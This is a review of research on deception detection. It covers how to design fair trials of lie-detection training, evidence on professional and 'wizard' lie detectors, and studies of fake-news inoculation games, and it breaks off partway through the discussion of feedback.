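Kassin and colleagues recommend that police officers have suspicion based on evidence before they begin an interrogation that presumes guilt. Under that rule, an officer who thinks a suspect looks dishonest could investigate further, but would need more than the suspect's manner to start such an interrogation.

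## Testing whether a training programme works

Trainees can score higher after a course without getting better at telling lies from truths. They may have grown more suspicious, tried harder, had easier statements to judge or been lucky. A fair test rules out each of these explanations.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Assign people to the groups at random | Crediting the course with differences that already existed |
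| Give an untrained group the same test | Mistaking practice or easier statements for learning |
| Give another group a placebo course | Crediting the content with the effects of attention and effort |
| Use many senders, none of whom appear in the course | Generalising from the habits of a few people |
| Score lies and truths separately | Mistaking suspicion for skill |
| Test again later, and on other kinds of lies | Mistaking a brief or narrow gain for a general one |
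| Recruit enough people and choose the analysis in advance | Mistaking luck for an effect, or missing a real one |

### Comparing trainees with an untrained group

Courses look most effective in studies without an untrained control group. Two studies of Agent99 Trainer had no such group, and their average improvement, weighted by number of participants, was 0.69 standard deviations. Six other studies tested both trained and untrained groups before and after training. Hauch and colleagues subtracted the untrained group's improvement from the trainees' improvement in each study and found a weighted average difference of 0.18 standard deviations.

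This contrast is a reason to be cautious about results from studies without a control group, but it doesn't show how much those studies exaggerate the effect of training. The two figures are different measures, and Agent99 Trainer may have been better than the other courses. Still, scores can clearly change without training, as they did in the untrained group of older adults in the 2019 experiment.

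People may score higher after a course because the second set of statements is easier than the first. Researchers can prevent this by having half of each group judge set A before the course and set B after it, while the other half judge them in the opposite order. They still need an untrained group, because people may also improve with practice or lose interest.

Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a course may differ from those who don't. Researchers assigned participants to groups at random in 20 of the 30 studies in Hauch and colleagues' main analysis, and the reports of the other ten don't explain how the groups were formed. If an employer can only assign whole classes or police stations, the trial needs many of them, because people in the same class share a trainer and may share habits. Researchers should also compare trained officers with untrained officers, not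 with students.

With random assignment and large groups, a single test after the course is enough. A test beforehand shows whether the groups started at the same level, but it also gives everyone practice and may make them more alert to lying. Docan-Morgan (2007), in *Training Law Enforcement Officers to Detect Deception*, reviewed 15 training studies and complained that researchers planned their courses without first finding out what the trainees could already do, so they couldn't know whether a group had trouble recognising lies, truths or both. This is a good reason to test trainees before designing a course, but such a test doesn't replace a control group.

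### Bogus training as a placebo

Levine and colleagues suspected that any course might improve accuracy just by making people examine statements more critically. They tested this using training in nonverbal behaviour in four studies, published together in 2005.

In Study 1, one group learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying. A second group took a bogus course on four cues that research had found to be unrelated to lying, and a third had no training. The bogus group was the most accurate and the group with supposedly valid training was the least accurate, results Levine later called "initially inexplicable". The advantage of the bogus course did not replicate in Study 2.

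For Study 3, the researchers coded the behaviour in the recordings and found that three of the four "valid" cues indicated honesty in these senders, so trainees would make more mistakes the more closely they followed their instructions.

In Study 4, the researchers based the training on this coding, so the valid course taught cues that distinguished lies from truths in the test recordings. Untrained judges were 50% accurate, those with bogus training 56% and those with valid training 58%. Comparing the valid course only with no training would have shown a gain of eight percentage points, about twice the average in the field, but the bogus course produced a gain of six points without teaching anything useful.

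Both trained groups also answered "lie" more often than the untrained group (d = 0.81), and their accuracy improved only on lies. But suspicion alone can't explain their higher overall scores, because the untrained judges would still have scored 50% if they had answered "lie" more often. Closer attention or luck could explain the rest of the bogus group's gain.

Study 4 is strong evidence that comparing trained people with untrained people can mislead, but weaker evidence that the content of training never matters. According to Docan-Morgan, the training was a five-minute video lecture, and courses that short have had no measurable effect on average. The cues were also weak. The largest difference between lies and truths was 0.35 standard deviations, so a judge who measured that cue perfectly and used only that cue would have been right about 57% of the time.

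Other research has not established how large the placebo effect is. The average effect of bogus training and bogus feedback is 0.153, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.337, which includes both zero and the average effect of real courses. The placebo effect could therefore account for none of the usual gain or for all of it. The results of the five studies in this average also varied more than chance would explain, so the uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests. Three of the studies were by Levine and colleagues, and the other two gave people false feedback instead of a bogus course.

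A good placebo matches the real course in length, medium and number of cues. It should also teach the same kind of cues, whether signs of lying or signs of truth, because Masip and colleagues found that even worthless signs shift people's answers in the direction taught. Trainees must find the placebo believable, as in the experiments that compared micro-expression training with lessons on neutral faces. Researchers should also check that the bogus cues are uninformative in the test recordings, because Study 1 shows that a cue's link to lying can differ between those recordings and earlier research.

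In a trial with all three groups, the difference between the real course and no training is the total benefit to an employer. The difference between the real course and the placebo is the part of that benefit that depends on the course's content. If that part is close to zero, a short reminder to pay attention might do as much good as the course.

### Why a test needs many senders

The recordings in these experiments showed only two senders, each telling four truths and four lies. They differed from each other on seven of the eight coded cues, by as much as 2.72 standard deviations, far more than lies differed from truths on any cue. Even the same person's behaviour varied from one truthful statement to the next, by 0.41 to 0.84 standard deviations on some cues. A trainee who relied on such cues would mostly be responding to who was speaking.

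Adding judges doesn't solve this problem, because a buyer wants to know how well the course works on people other than those two.

To measure the effect of the number of senders, Levine, Daiku and Masip simulated experiments with the same total number of judgments but different numbers of senders and judges. The table shows how much average accuracy varied between simulated experiments with 1,000 judgments each.

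| Senders | Judges | Standard deviation of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 points |
| 2 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.8 points |

With a single sender, doubling the number of judges from 500 to 1,000 reduced the standard deviation only from 6.2 to 6.0 points. Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend at least 500 judgments in total and suggest 20 senders with 50 judges. They consider fewer than 200 judgments clearly inadequate.

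These figures describe the accuracy of one group. Showing the same senders to trained and untrained judges cancels some of the variation, but not the differences in how well the taught cues work on each sender. A training trial should therefore use at least 20 senders.

Tests of interview training usually collect too few judgments. Each trainee questions a different person, which gives a good range of senders, but makes only one judgment. The two experiments on disclosing evidence, for example, produced only about 80 judgments each. Researchers could improve such trials considerably by having each trainee interview several people, although that takes more time and more mock suspects.

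### Why the test statements must be new

The researchers in Study 4 tested the valid course on the same recordings they had used to develop it. This was reasonable in an experiment about placebos, because they wanted the valid course to have every advantage. But a provider who tests a course this way will usually make it look more effective than it is.

To avoid this problem, which statisticians call overfitting, course designers should divide the recordings into two parts before anyone looks for cues in them. One part supplies the cues and the practice examples, and nobody opens the other until the final test. All of a sender's statements should go in the same part. If the same man appears in both, trainees may learn during practice that he always hesitates, and then recognise his habits in the test without learning anything about other people.

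Testing trainees on independent recordings matters most when a laboratory teaches cues from its own research. Docan-Morgan found that four training studies by deTurck and his colleagues took their content from a single experiment deTurck published in 1985. Vrij likewise based a 1994 course on a single 1993 study of his own. If a laboratory also tests trainees on the recordings in which it found the cues, their success is little evidence that the course would work elsewhere.

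### Scoring the answers

A report on a training trial should give each group's accuracy on lies, accuracy on truths, discrimination (d′), response bias (c) and confidence. After each judgment, researchers should ask participants how confident they are and compare their confidence with their accuracy, because a course can raise one without the other.

Most researchers calculate one score for each judge and then compare the group averages. Zloteanu and Vuorre point out that this treats the senders in the test as the only senders of interest, an error called the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. It makes results look more certain than they are, because a different set of senders might have produced a different result. They prefer a model that estimates the effects of judges and senders together, which avoids this error. They demonstrate it on simulated data that imitate a real trial comparing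 emotion training, bogus training and no training.

Levine is less optimistic about this kind of solution. He expects that studies of cues would almost never find a significant result if their analyses allowed for variation between senders and corrected for the number of cues tested. This is less of a problem for training trials, which can test one main comparison instead of many cues. But his warning does apply to trials with few senders, where a sound analysis will often be inconclusive.

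Researchers should choose the main measure and the analysis before seeing any results. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reports that different analyses of the same data can produce inconsistent findings. A provider who tries several measures and advertises only the most favourable result can therefore make an ineffective course look successful.

It also helps to decide in advance what counts as success. Docan-Morgan suggests objectives such as identifying truths and lies with at least 70% accuracy. A fixed percentage is easy to understand, but whether trainees reach it depends on how well the senders lie as well as on the training. A better target would be a minimum gain in d′ over the placebo group and a maximum false-alarm rate.

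### Relevance, retention and transfer

In their 2003 review, Frank and Feeley argued that a study must meet six challenges before it can show whether people should receive training:

1. Relevance: the lies in the study should resemble those that the trainees face.
2. High stakes: senders should have a good deal to gain or lose.
3. Proper training: the course should be a serious attempt to teach the skill.
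4. Proper testing: the test should measure that skill accurately.
5. Generalisability across situations: the benefit should extend to other kinds of lies and settings.
6. Generalisability over time: the benefit should last.

They concluded that most training studies fell short on many of these.

Making a test more realistic often makes it harder to know who is lying. Docan-Morgan objects that experimenters tell students what to lie about, when and for how long, whereas many real lies are spontaneous. But experimenters know which statements are false, which is rarely certain in police interviews. Hauch and colleagues suggest using real cases of perjury, or true and false alibis, where other evidence has established the facts. To raise the stakes in the laboratory, they propose paying speakers in advance and making them return much of the money if somebody detects their lie.

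Researchers have tested some courses in very short forms. According to Docan-Morgan, the Reid training in Kassin and Fong's experiment consisted of a 15-minute video excerpt and ten minutes of reading. A full course includes more, but a provider cannot reasonably dismiss the experiment's poor result without publishing a fair test of the full course.

Matsumoto and colleagues designed their course for law enforcement officers around published guidelines, including those of Frank and Feeley, and gave priority to teaching indicators that research supported. Their results differed between mock crimes and opinions, which shows why transfer needs its own test. If they had used only one kind of video, they would have concluded either that the course worked or that it failed, depending on which kind they chose.

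To test retention, researchers need new statements and a control group that also returns for the second test. Trainees should not have a refresher beforehand, or the test will measure its effects as well. If new statements are scarce, researchers can test some trainees immediately and others after several months, which also avoids the effects of repeated practice. For training in questioning, they should also check whether trainees still use the method at work.

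### How many people a trial needs

Researchers normally plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² = 15.7 / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For an average course with a g of 0.33, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.109, or about 145 people in each group.

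Detecting a small advantage over a placebo takes a much larger trial. In Study 4, the valid course beat the bogus one by two percentage points. On a test of 20 statements, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a two-point difference is a g of about 0.18. A trial would need about 485 people in each group to detect it.

| Difference to detect | g on 20 statements | People per group, 20 statements | People per group, 40 statements |
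|---|---|---|---|
| Average course against no training | 0.33 | 145 | 72 |
| Average effect in unpublished studies | 0.20 | 393 | 196 |
| Two-point advantage over a placebo | 0.18 | 485 | 242 |

The last column assumes that judges' scores differ mainly by chance. If so, doubling the number of statements per judge halves the number of judges needed, as long as they don't get tired. None of these figures accounts for differences between senders, so they are minimums even when the test includes many senders.

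Past studies were much smaller. The 30 studies in Hauch and colleagues' main analysis had an average of 120 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size would have about a 44% chance of detecting an average training effect, and only about a 17% chance of detecting a two-point advantage over a placebo. A nonsignificant difference between a course and a placebo is therefore weak evidence that the course's content is useless.

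Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With 60 people in each group, a difference must reach 0.36 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.33, every significant result will overstate it. A provider who runs several small trials and publishes only the successful ones will give buyers an inflated figure, even if every published number is correct.

### Reading a claim of success

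These questions apply to a research paper or a provider's brochure:

- If trainees catch more lies, how many honest people do they accuse, and how does that compare with untrained people?
- If scores rose during the course, how much did an untrained group improve on the same statements?
- Did the researchers compare the course directly with a placebo? It isn't enough that the course significantly outperformed no training and the placebo didn't.
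- How many senders were in the test, and did any of them also appear in the course or in the research that produced its cues?
- Did trainees make enough judgments for the result to be more than luck?
- How long after the course was the last test, and did trainees have a refresher before it?
- Has anybody who doesn't sell the course repeated the result with other senders?

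## Selecting skilled people instead: police, other professionals and rare experts

An organisation could also look for people who are already good at detecting lies. It can't find them by occupation or years of service, because professionals do no better on average than other people who judge the same statements. A few individuals may have exceptional skill, but most people differ so little that a high score on a short test mostly reflects luck.

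### Professionals compared with other people

Bond and DePaulo treated as experts anyone whose job exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 of the studies in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, experts and other people judged the same messages, which gave 20 comparisons. The experts did very slightly worse (d = −0.025, interval −0.105 to 0.055). The top of that interval, an expert advantage of 0.055 standard deviations, is about 0.6 percentage points on a test of 20 statements. Doubling the interval's width to allow for differences between the studies would raise the largest plausible advantage to only about 1.5 points.

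Experts were about as accurate as other people at detecting deception after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences in the messages and conditions used to test the two groups. Experts were right 53.8% of the time and other people 53.3%, and the standardised measure of accuracy was practically identical (0.388 and 0.387). Without the adjustment, the averages were 54.5% and 53.3%.

In the same comparison, experts believed 52.3% of messages and other people believed 55.7%, which suggests that experts are more sceptical. But the difference was smaller and not statistically significant in studies where both groups judged the same messages. Bond and DePaulo point out that experts in these experiments rarely judge their peers, whereas student judges often assess students from their own university. Judging outsiders may therefore explain some of the suspicion that people attribute to police work.

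Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar*, reached a similar conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Professionals averaged 55.5% accuracy and students 54.2%. More experienced people did slightly worse, but experience explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy (r = −0.08). Confidence, age, education and gender were not significantly related to accuracy. Employers therefore can't use experience, education or confidence to identify people who are good at detecting lies.

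Aamodt and Custer caution that the experiments may have been too artificial to reveal professional skill. At work, professionals can notice that a story makes no sense, that someone avoids a question or that two witnesses disagree. This is a fair objection to experiments with short videos, but it can't fully explain the professionals' low accuracy, because the 30 experienced investigators who questioned mock suspects however they liked were still right only 56.7% of the time.

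### Groups that have done better

Some groups of professionals have scored far above average. In 1991, Ekman and another psychologist, Maureen O'Sullivan, published a test of 509 people, including Secret Service agents, other federal officers, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and students. Everyone watched ten people who were either lying or telling the truth about their feelings. The 34 Secret Service agents averaged 64%, and no other group did better than chance. Ekman and O'Sullivan thought the agents might have learned to notice behaviour by scanning crowds for threats.

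Guessing would almost never produce an average of 64%, because the average of 34 people guessing on ten videos each has a standard deviation of only 2.7 points. But everyone saw the same ten senders. If Secret Service agents share a habit, such as paying attention to a particular kind of nervousness, that habit might work on those ten people and fail with others. Small groups can also score well below chance on a short test, as the 32 parole officers in Porter and colleagues' study did when they scored 40.4% before their training.

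*A Few Can Catch a Liar* (Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank, 1999) also reported groups that did well, this time at judging whether speakers were lying about their opinions. A group of federal officers averaged 73% accuracy, clinical psychologists with a special interest in deception 68%, and a group of Los Angeles sheriffs 67%. A mixed group of law-enforcement officers averaged 51%.

These results are evidence that some people can do much better than chance, but they don't support selecting people by occupation. The sheriffs were chosen by their department as outstanding interrogators, and the psychologists had chosen to attend a workshop on deception. The mixed group had similar jobs and did no better than guessing. If the successful groups had real skill, it was linked to interest or reputation rather than occupation.

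### Whether officers need lies with higher stakes

O'Sullivan argued that many experiments fail to detect police skill because the people being judged have too little at stake. She believed that people become good at detecting the particular lies they meet at work. Bower's Science News article *Lie defectives* describes O'Sullivan's finding that some psychotherapists quickly recognise lies about feelings and some police officers quickly recognise lies about crimes.

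In 2009, O'Sullivan and colleagues compared results from 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries. Officers who judged high-stakes lies averaged about 67% accuracy, compared with 55% for those who judged low-stakes lies. In one of the most realistic studies, published in 2004, Mann, Vrij and Bull showed 99 British officers clips from interviews with real suspects. The officers recognised 66% of the lies and 64% of the truths, so they weren't simply assuming that suspects were lying. Officers who mentioned attending to the suspect's story did better, and those who mentioned signs such as averted eyes did worse.

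O'Sullivan and colleagues found a 12-point difference between types of lie, which does not show that police detect lies better than other people. High-stakes lies may be easier for everybody to detect, or researchers may have chosen clips in which the suspects lied badly. Mann and colleagues did not test laypeople on the same clips. Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft later showed police officers and other people 36 videos of people in real high-stakes situations. The police scored 72% and the others 68%, a much smaller difference than the one between types of lie.

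It is unclear whether high stakes make lies easier to detect. In 20 studies that varied senders' motivation experimentally, Bond and DePaulo found that judges did slightly better with motivated senders (d = 0.17). The advantage disappeared when they compared studies of motivated senders with studies of unmotivated ones. In that comparison, motivated senders looked less honest whether or not they were lying.

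Officers can also fail to detect very serious lies. Vrij and Mann showed police officers real public appeals for help in finding missing relatives, in which some of the speakers had killed the relative themselves. According to *The truth about lies* (2010), a review of research on high-stakes deception, the officers did no better than chance. The review also cites a study in which psychopaths were more than twice as likely as other offenders to get parole after an interview, although they reoffend more often and lie a great deal. This evidence is indirect, because parole boards consider more than honesty, but it does not suggest that experienced interviewers see through practised liars.

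O'Sullivan's argument is therefore a good reason to test officers on the lies they actually face, but not yet to assume that they will do well, or much better than anyone else given the same material.

### The 29 "wizards"

O'Sullivan and Ekman also searched for exceptional individuals. In 2004 they reported finding 29 "wizards" of deception detection among some 12,000 people. The search used three tests of ten videos each:

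1. Everyone took a test about opinions. Those who reported at least nine correct answers could go on to the other tests.
2. They then took a test about a mock theft and another about feelings. Anyone who got at least eight right on either of these counted as a wizard.

Nine out of ten sounds impressive, but among 12,000 people some will achieve it by luck. Charles Bond, who had worked with DePaulo, and Ahmet Uysal calculated in 2007 how many wizards luck would produce. Let x be the chance of passing the opinion test, y the chance of passing the theft test and z the chance of passing the feelings test. The chance of passing at least one of the last two is y + z − yz, because simply adding y and z would count people who passed both tests twice. The chance of becoming a wizard is then:

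x(y + z − yz)

For someone who answers by flipping a coin, x is 11/1,024, or 1.07%, because 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers have nine or more correct. y and z are each 56/1,024, or 5.47%, the chance of getting eight or more correct. The formula gives 0.0107 × 0.1064, or about 0.00114. That is about 14 people in 12,000, close to the 15 that Bond and Uysal reported.

But most people do better than chance. When Bond and Uysal used students' actual scores, the formula predicted that 70 people of ordinary ability would qualify as wizards by luck. O'Sullivan and Ekman had found fewer than half that many.

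The prediction of 70 depends on how many people took all three tests. O'Sullivan and Ekman invited only those who did well on the opinion test, and Bond and Uysal did not know how many of them took the other two. They calculated that luck would produce 29 wizards if 114 people had taken all three. This implies that someone with ordinary student skill had about a 25.4% chance (29/114) of passing at least one of the later tests. At that rate, the prediction of 70 implies that about 275 of the 12,000 would have passed the opinion test.

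| People who completed the later tests | Wizards expected from ordinary skill and luck |
|---|---|
| 275 | 70 |
| 114 | 29 |
| 50 | 13 |

Luck could explain the 29 wizards if 114 or more people completed the tests, but not if only 50 did, because 29 is far more than the 13 that luck would then be expected to produce. The critique shows that the evidence is inadequate, but not that the wizards had no skill. Bond and Uysal allowed that there may be real wizards whom nobody has yet identified.

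The evidence is weaker because people reported their own scores. If everyone guessed at random, five times as many people would get at least eight right as would get at least nine. So if some people who got eight claimed nine, many more lucky guessers could have reached the later tests.

O'Sullivan replied the same year that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented the selection procedure, ignored one class of experts, and confused theoretical odds with the distribution of real scores. The last objection has some merit for the figure of 15, which is based on coin-flipping, but less for the figure of 70, which is based on real students' scores.

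She later offered another argument for real skill. By then the number of experts had risen to 50, and none of them was a student, although she and Ekman had examined thousands of students. If luck produced the experts, about 12 in every 2,000 students should have qualified with the scores that Bond and Uysal used. This argument works only if students had the same opportunity to take all three tests, because a student who took just one could not have been identified as an expert.

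In 2008, Charles Bond accused Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank of scoring one published study incompetently and withholding data in another. They replied in *Scoring and reporting* (2008) that his claims relied on "a tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript that he cited without their permission. Outsiders can't settle a dispute about unpublished data from the two sides' accounts, but they could if an independent group had scored the tests and released the results.

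### Two officers who passed a retest

A second test on new material can help distinguish skill from luck. Someone who scored 80% on the first test by luck should fall to about 54%, while someone who scored 80% through skill should stay near that level.

Gary Bond, a different psychologist from Charles Bond, used this method in a 2008 study. He filmed paroled felons making true and false statements and showed the recordings to 112 law-enforcement officers and 122 students. Two participants stood out, both Native American women who worked as correctional officers for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. They scored above 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second. They distinguished lies from truths well and had no marked bias towards either answer.

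The two officers are better evidence of individual skill than the 29 wizards, because the officers' scores did not fall on the second assessment. Their results also give some support to O'Sullivan's view, since correctional officers regularly deal with people like the parolees in the recordings.

Gary Bond also tracked the two officers' eye movements and concluded that they made fast decisions from nonverbal cues. This is surprising because such cues are usually weak. The officers may have noticed combinations of cues that researchers don't measure, or the parolees may have been unusually easy to read for people who knew the prison population well. Both assessments used parolees as senders, so the study doesn't show whether the officers would do equally well with travellers, job applicants or students. Two people are also too few to show what kind of experience produces such skill, if experience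 produces it at all.

For most people, a good lie detection score one week does little to predict their score the next. Leach and colleagues, in *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), had university students judge videos in two sessions a week apart. When the videos showed adults giving true or invented accounts, students who did well in the first session were not significantly more likely to do well in the second. When the videos showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong, scores were highly consistent between sessions, but the students still had difficulty telling who was lying.

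A selection test needs both reliability and accuracy, because a judge can score consistently without being accurate. For example, a judge who always trusts confident children will get similar scores each time if the mix of children stays similar, but those scores can be mediocre.

### How much people differ in ability

In 2008, Charles Bond and DePaulo analysed 247 samples of judges to measure how much people in general differ in judging deception, which retesting a few individuals can't show. According to Bower, the data covered 19,801 judges and 2,945 senders from 142 studies.

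Bond and DePaulo separated real differences in ability from luck. The variance of a set of scores (the standard deviation squared) is roughly the variance in true ability plus the variance from luck. If true ability had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, scores on a test of 20 statements would have a standard deviation of about 11.2 points, compared with 11.1 from luck alone. Nobody could detect that difference in one ordinary study, so they needed many studies to estimate how much ability varies.

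They concluded that true ability to detect lies has a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The best individuals scored no higher than chance would produce among so many people. Judges differed more in how readily they believed others, and the people they judged differed a great deal in how honest they seemed. Bower reports that judges more often believed liars who seemed credible than truth-tellers who did not.

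A selection test that counts only how many lies people catch will mostly select those who are reluctant to believe others, because people differ mainly in how trusting they are.

O'Sullivan disagreed with the conclusion, telling Bower that people do differ significantly in accuracy "if you pick your subjects appropriately". Many of the judges in the analysis were students with no reason to be good at detecting lies, and many of the lies were trivial. If skill exists mainly among certain professionals judging certain lies, averaging over everyone would hide it. But a substantial minority of the studies tested people with relevant experience, and they showed no advantage.

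Data from Levine, Daiku and Masip give an independent estimate. The judges' scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with 2.5 expected from luck, so true differences in ability would have a standard deviation of √(3² − 2.5²), or about 1.7 points. This is larger than Bond and DePaulo's estimate but still small, and it is uncertain because it is based on only 50 people.

The table uses these figures to calculate how much an organisation would gain by selecting the best tenth of candidates. It assumes that ability follows a bell curve and that candidates average 54%. The last row shows the gain if ability varied much more than either estimate suggests.

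| Standard deviation of true ability | Gain after a test of 20 statements | After 100 statements | After 400 statements | With a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 1.7 points | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 7.9 points | 8.8 points |

The average training course adds 3.7 points. If Bond and DePaulo are right, even perfect selection would add less than half as much, and selecting people with a realistic test would add almost nothing. Selection would work better than training only if people differed far more than these studies suggest. People in a specialised group might differ that much, but showing this would require evidence from that group.

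An organisation can change what its judges see and hear more easily than it can select skilled judges. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who had previously seen a sender were 55.9% accurate, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not. People who could both see and hear the sender did considerably better than people who watched without sound (d = 0.44). Both differences are much larger than the difference between experts and non-experts.

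The bell curve in the table may miss a few very unusual people. If one person in 1,000 could get 85% right and everyone else had an ability of exactly 54%, the standard deviation of ability would be 31 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.98 points. That is within Bond and DePaulo's limit of one point, so their analysis is compatible with about one such expert in 1,000 people, although it provides no evidence that they exist. One in 100 would be harder to reconcile with their analysis, because the standard deviation would be about 3 points.

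Research since 2020 has not resolved this. In a thesis at Goldsmiths, University of London, Kenrick (2023) applied a general theory of expertise to lie detection. According to that theory, experts in any field have practised a great deal, perform consistently over time and across situations, know how accurate they are and adapt to feedback. A single high score shows none of these qualities. No large independent attempt to find and retest wizards seems to have appeared in that period.

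### What a sound selection test needs

The search for wizards used short tests with strict pass marks, which would fail many real experts and still pass some lucky people. An expert who gets 85% right has only a 54% chance of scoring nine or more out of ten, the pass mark for the first test.

A longer first test would be fairer. Suppose that 12 of 12,000 candidates are real experts and the others judge 54% of statements correctly on average. If everyone judges 40 statements and needs 30 correct answers to pass, nearly all the experts should pass, but so should about 60 of the others by luck, so most of those who pass this stage would still be ordinary.

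The second test should use 100 new statements from new senders, with a pass mark of 70%. A person with ordinary ability has about one chance in 1,000 of passing, so probably none of the 60 lucky candidates would remain. An expert is almost certain to pass. This works only if the organisers ignore the first scores when deciding who passes, because averaging the two scores would give lucky candidates credit for their luck again.

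These calculations hold only if the test uses many senders, ideally a different one for each statement. The second test should also include another kind of lie. A candidate who recognises lies about theft but not about opinions may still be useful to a police force, as long as the force doesn't assign the candidate to other work because of the first result.

Organisers should fix the pass marks, the number of statements and the scoring rules before anyone takes the test. If they choose a pass mark after seeing the scores, they can always set it just below the top few scores and call those people exceptional. They should also report how many people started each stage, how many dropped out and how many failed, since the debate about the 29 wizards depends largely on a number of this kind.

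Someone with no stake in the result should score the answers, and candidates should never report their own scores. There should be separate pass marks for lies and truths, or a single one based on d′, so that a suspicious candidate can't pass by calling nearly everyone a liar.

The testing time may be hard to justify. If each statement takes about a minute, 12,000 people need 8,000 hours to complete the first test. That is almost 700 hours for every expert found, even on the optimistic assumption that one person in 1,000 is an expert. A national security agency that needs a few exceptional judges might consider that worthwhile, but a company with 300 employees would probably have no experts.

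Even a successful search would identify people who are good at spotting lies in recordings, and many jobs also require asking good questions. An employer hiring interviewers could instead have each candidate question several mock suspects and compare the candidate's judgments with the truth. This takes much more time per judgment, so it makes sense only for a short list of candidates. The employer would still have to repeat the test with new suspects before trusting the result.

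## What training has done for people judging deceptive text and model outputs

Games that teach people to recognise fake news have often made players more suspicious of all news without making them better at telling true from false. Giving players feedback has reduced this problem in some experiments. People more easily learn to recognise machine-generated text and faces, but they can't use that skill to judge whether the text is correct.

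### Games about fake news

Bad News is a free browser game that more than a million people have played. The player runs an imaginary fake-news business and gains followers by using six manipulation techniques, such as impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and provoking anger. The game is based on psychological inoculation, the idea that meeting a weak dose of manipulation and learning how it works helps people resist stronger doses later.

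In the early evaluations, players rated the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7 before and after the game. Their ratings of false headlines fell, which the researchers took as evidence that the game worked. But the drop can't show that players gained skill, just as catching more lies can't show it in a lie-detection course, because either result could come from greater suspicion of everything, true or false.

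Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. They measured how well players separated true from false headlines across every possible threshold between "false" and "true" on the rating scale. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), equals the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike d′, the AUC does not assume that impressions of true and false items follow bell curves with the same spread.

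Suppose a player rates two true headlines 6 and 5 and two false ones 4 and 2 before the game, then rates them 5, 4, 3 and 1 afterwards. The average for false headlines falls from 3 to 2, but only because the player has become one point more suspicious of every headline. The AUC is 1 both times, because both true headlines score higher than both false ones before and after the game.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that when the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling the two apart, but did make players more likely to rate any headline as false.

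*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists the results of this kind of analysis for 14 experiments. The table shows six of them, run by Roozenbeek, Basol, Maertens, Iyengar and their colleagues. The last two columns give the change after playing Bad News, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Discrimination | Shift towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
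| Roozenbeek, 2019 | About 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Maertens, 2021, first | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| Maertens, 2021, second | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, first | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Iyengar, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

All six shifts towards "false" were statistically significant, but discrimination improved significantly only in the first and last experiments. The game may not have caused the whole shift. In the first experiment by Maertens and colleagues, people who played Tetris instead also became more suspicious (0.55), perhaps because they were rating the headlines a second time. The choice of headlines also matters, since players in another experiment, from 2021, became more suspicious of one set (0.39) but hardly any more suspicious of another (0.07).

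Both improvements in discrimination are open to doubt. In the 2019 experiment, the true headlines had received so much news coverage that players already rated them near the top of the scale, while the researchers had made up the false ones. If players had only become more suspicious in general, they would have lowered their ratings of the false headlines and barely changed their ratings of the true ones, which would look like better discrimination.

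Iyengar and colleagues tested Indian participants with one set of Indian headlines before the game and another after it. Everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order. Discrimination did not improve (average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after), and bias did not change significantly. A test with 150 people could miss a change of about 0.2 standard deviations, but would be unlikely to miss one of 0.45.

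However, easier headlines can't fully explain the original result, because the participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either. The headlines were older by then, and Seabrooke and colleagues recruited people differently. Each test also had only two true headlines, so a player's opinion of a single story could change the score considerably.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why the game fails to improve discrimination:

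- It teaches people to spot misinformation but says little about how to recognise true news.
- Some of the techniques it warns against also appear in reliable sources. Reputable newspapers, for example, can be highly polarised.
- It teaches explicit rules, although people judge headlines better than chance even when they say they are guessing or using intuition.

The first two reasons also apply to lie-detection courses that teach only signs of lying, many of which honest people show too.

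### Adding feedback to the games

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the problem by having players judge a few headlines after the game and telling them how well they had done. In the first of six experiments, 191 people rated 12 social media posts, played Bad News and then rated 12 new posts. After rating each new post, half of them learned whether they were right and which manipulation technique, if any, the post used.

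A week later, everyone rated the original posts again. Compared with people who had only played the game, those who received feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03, whereas greater suspicion would have lowered both.

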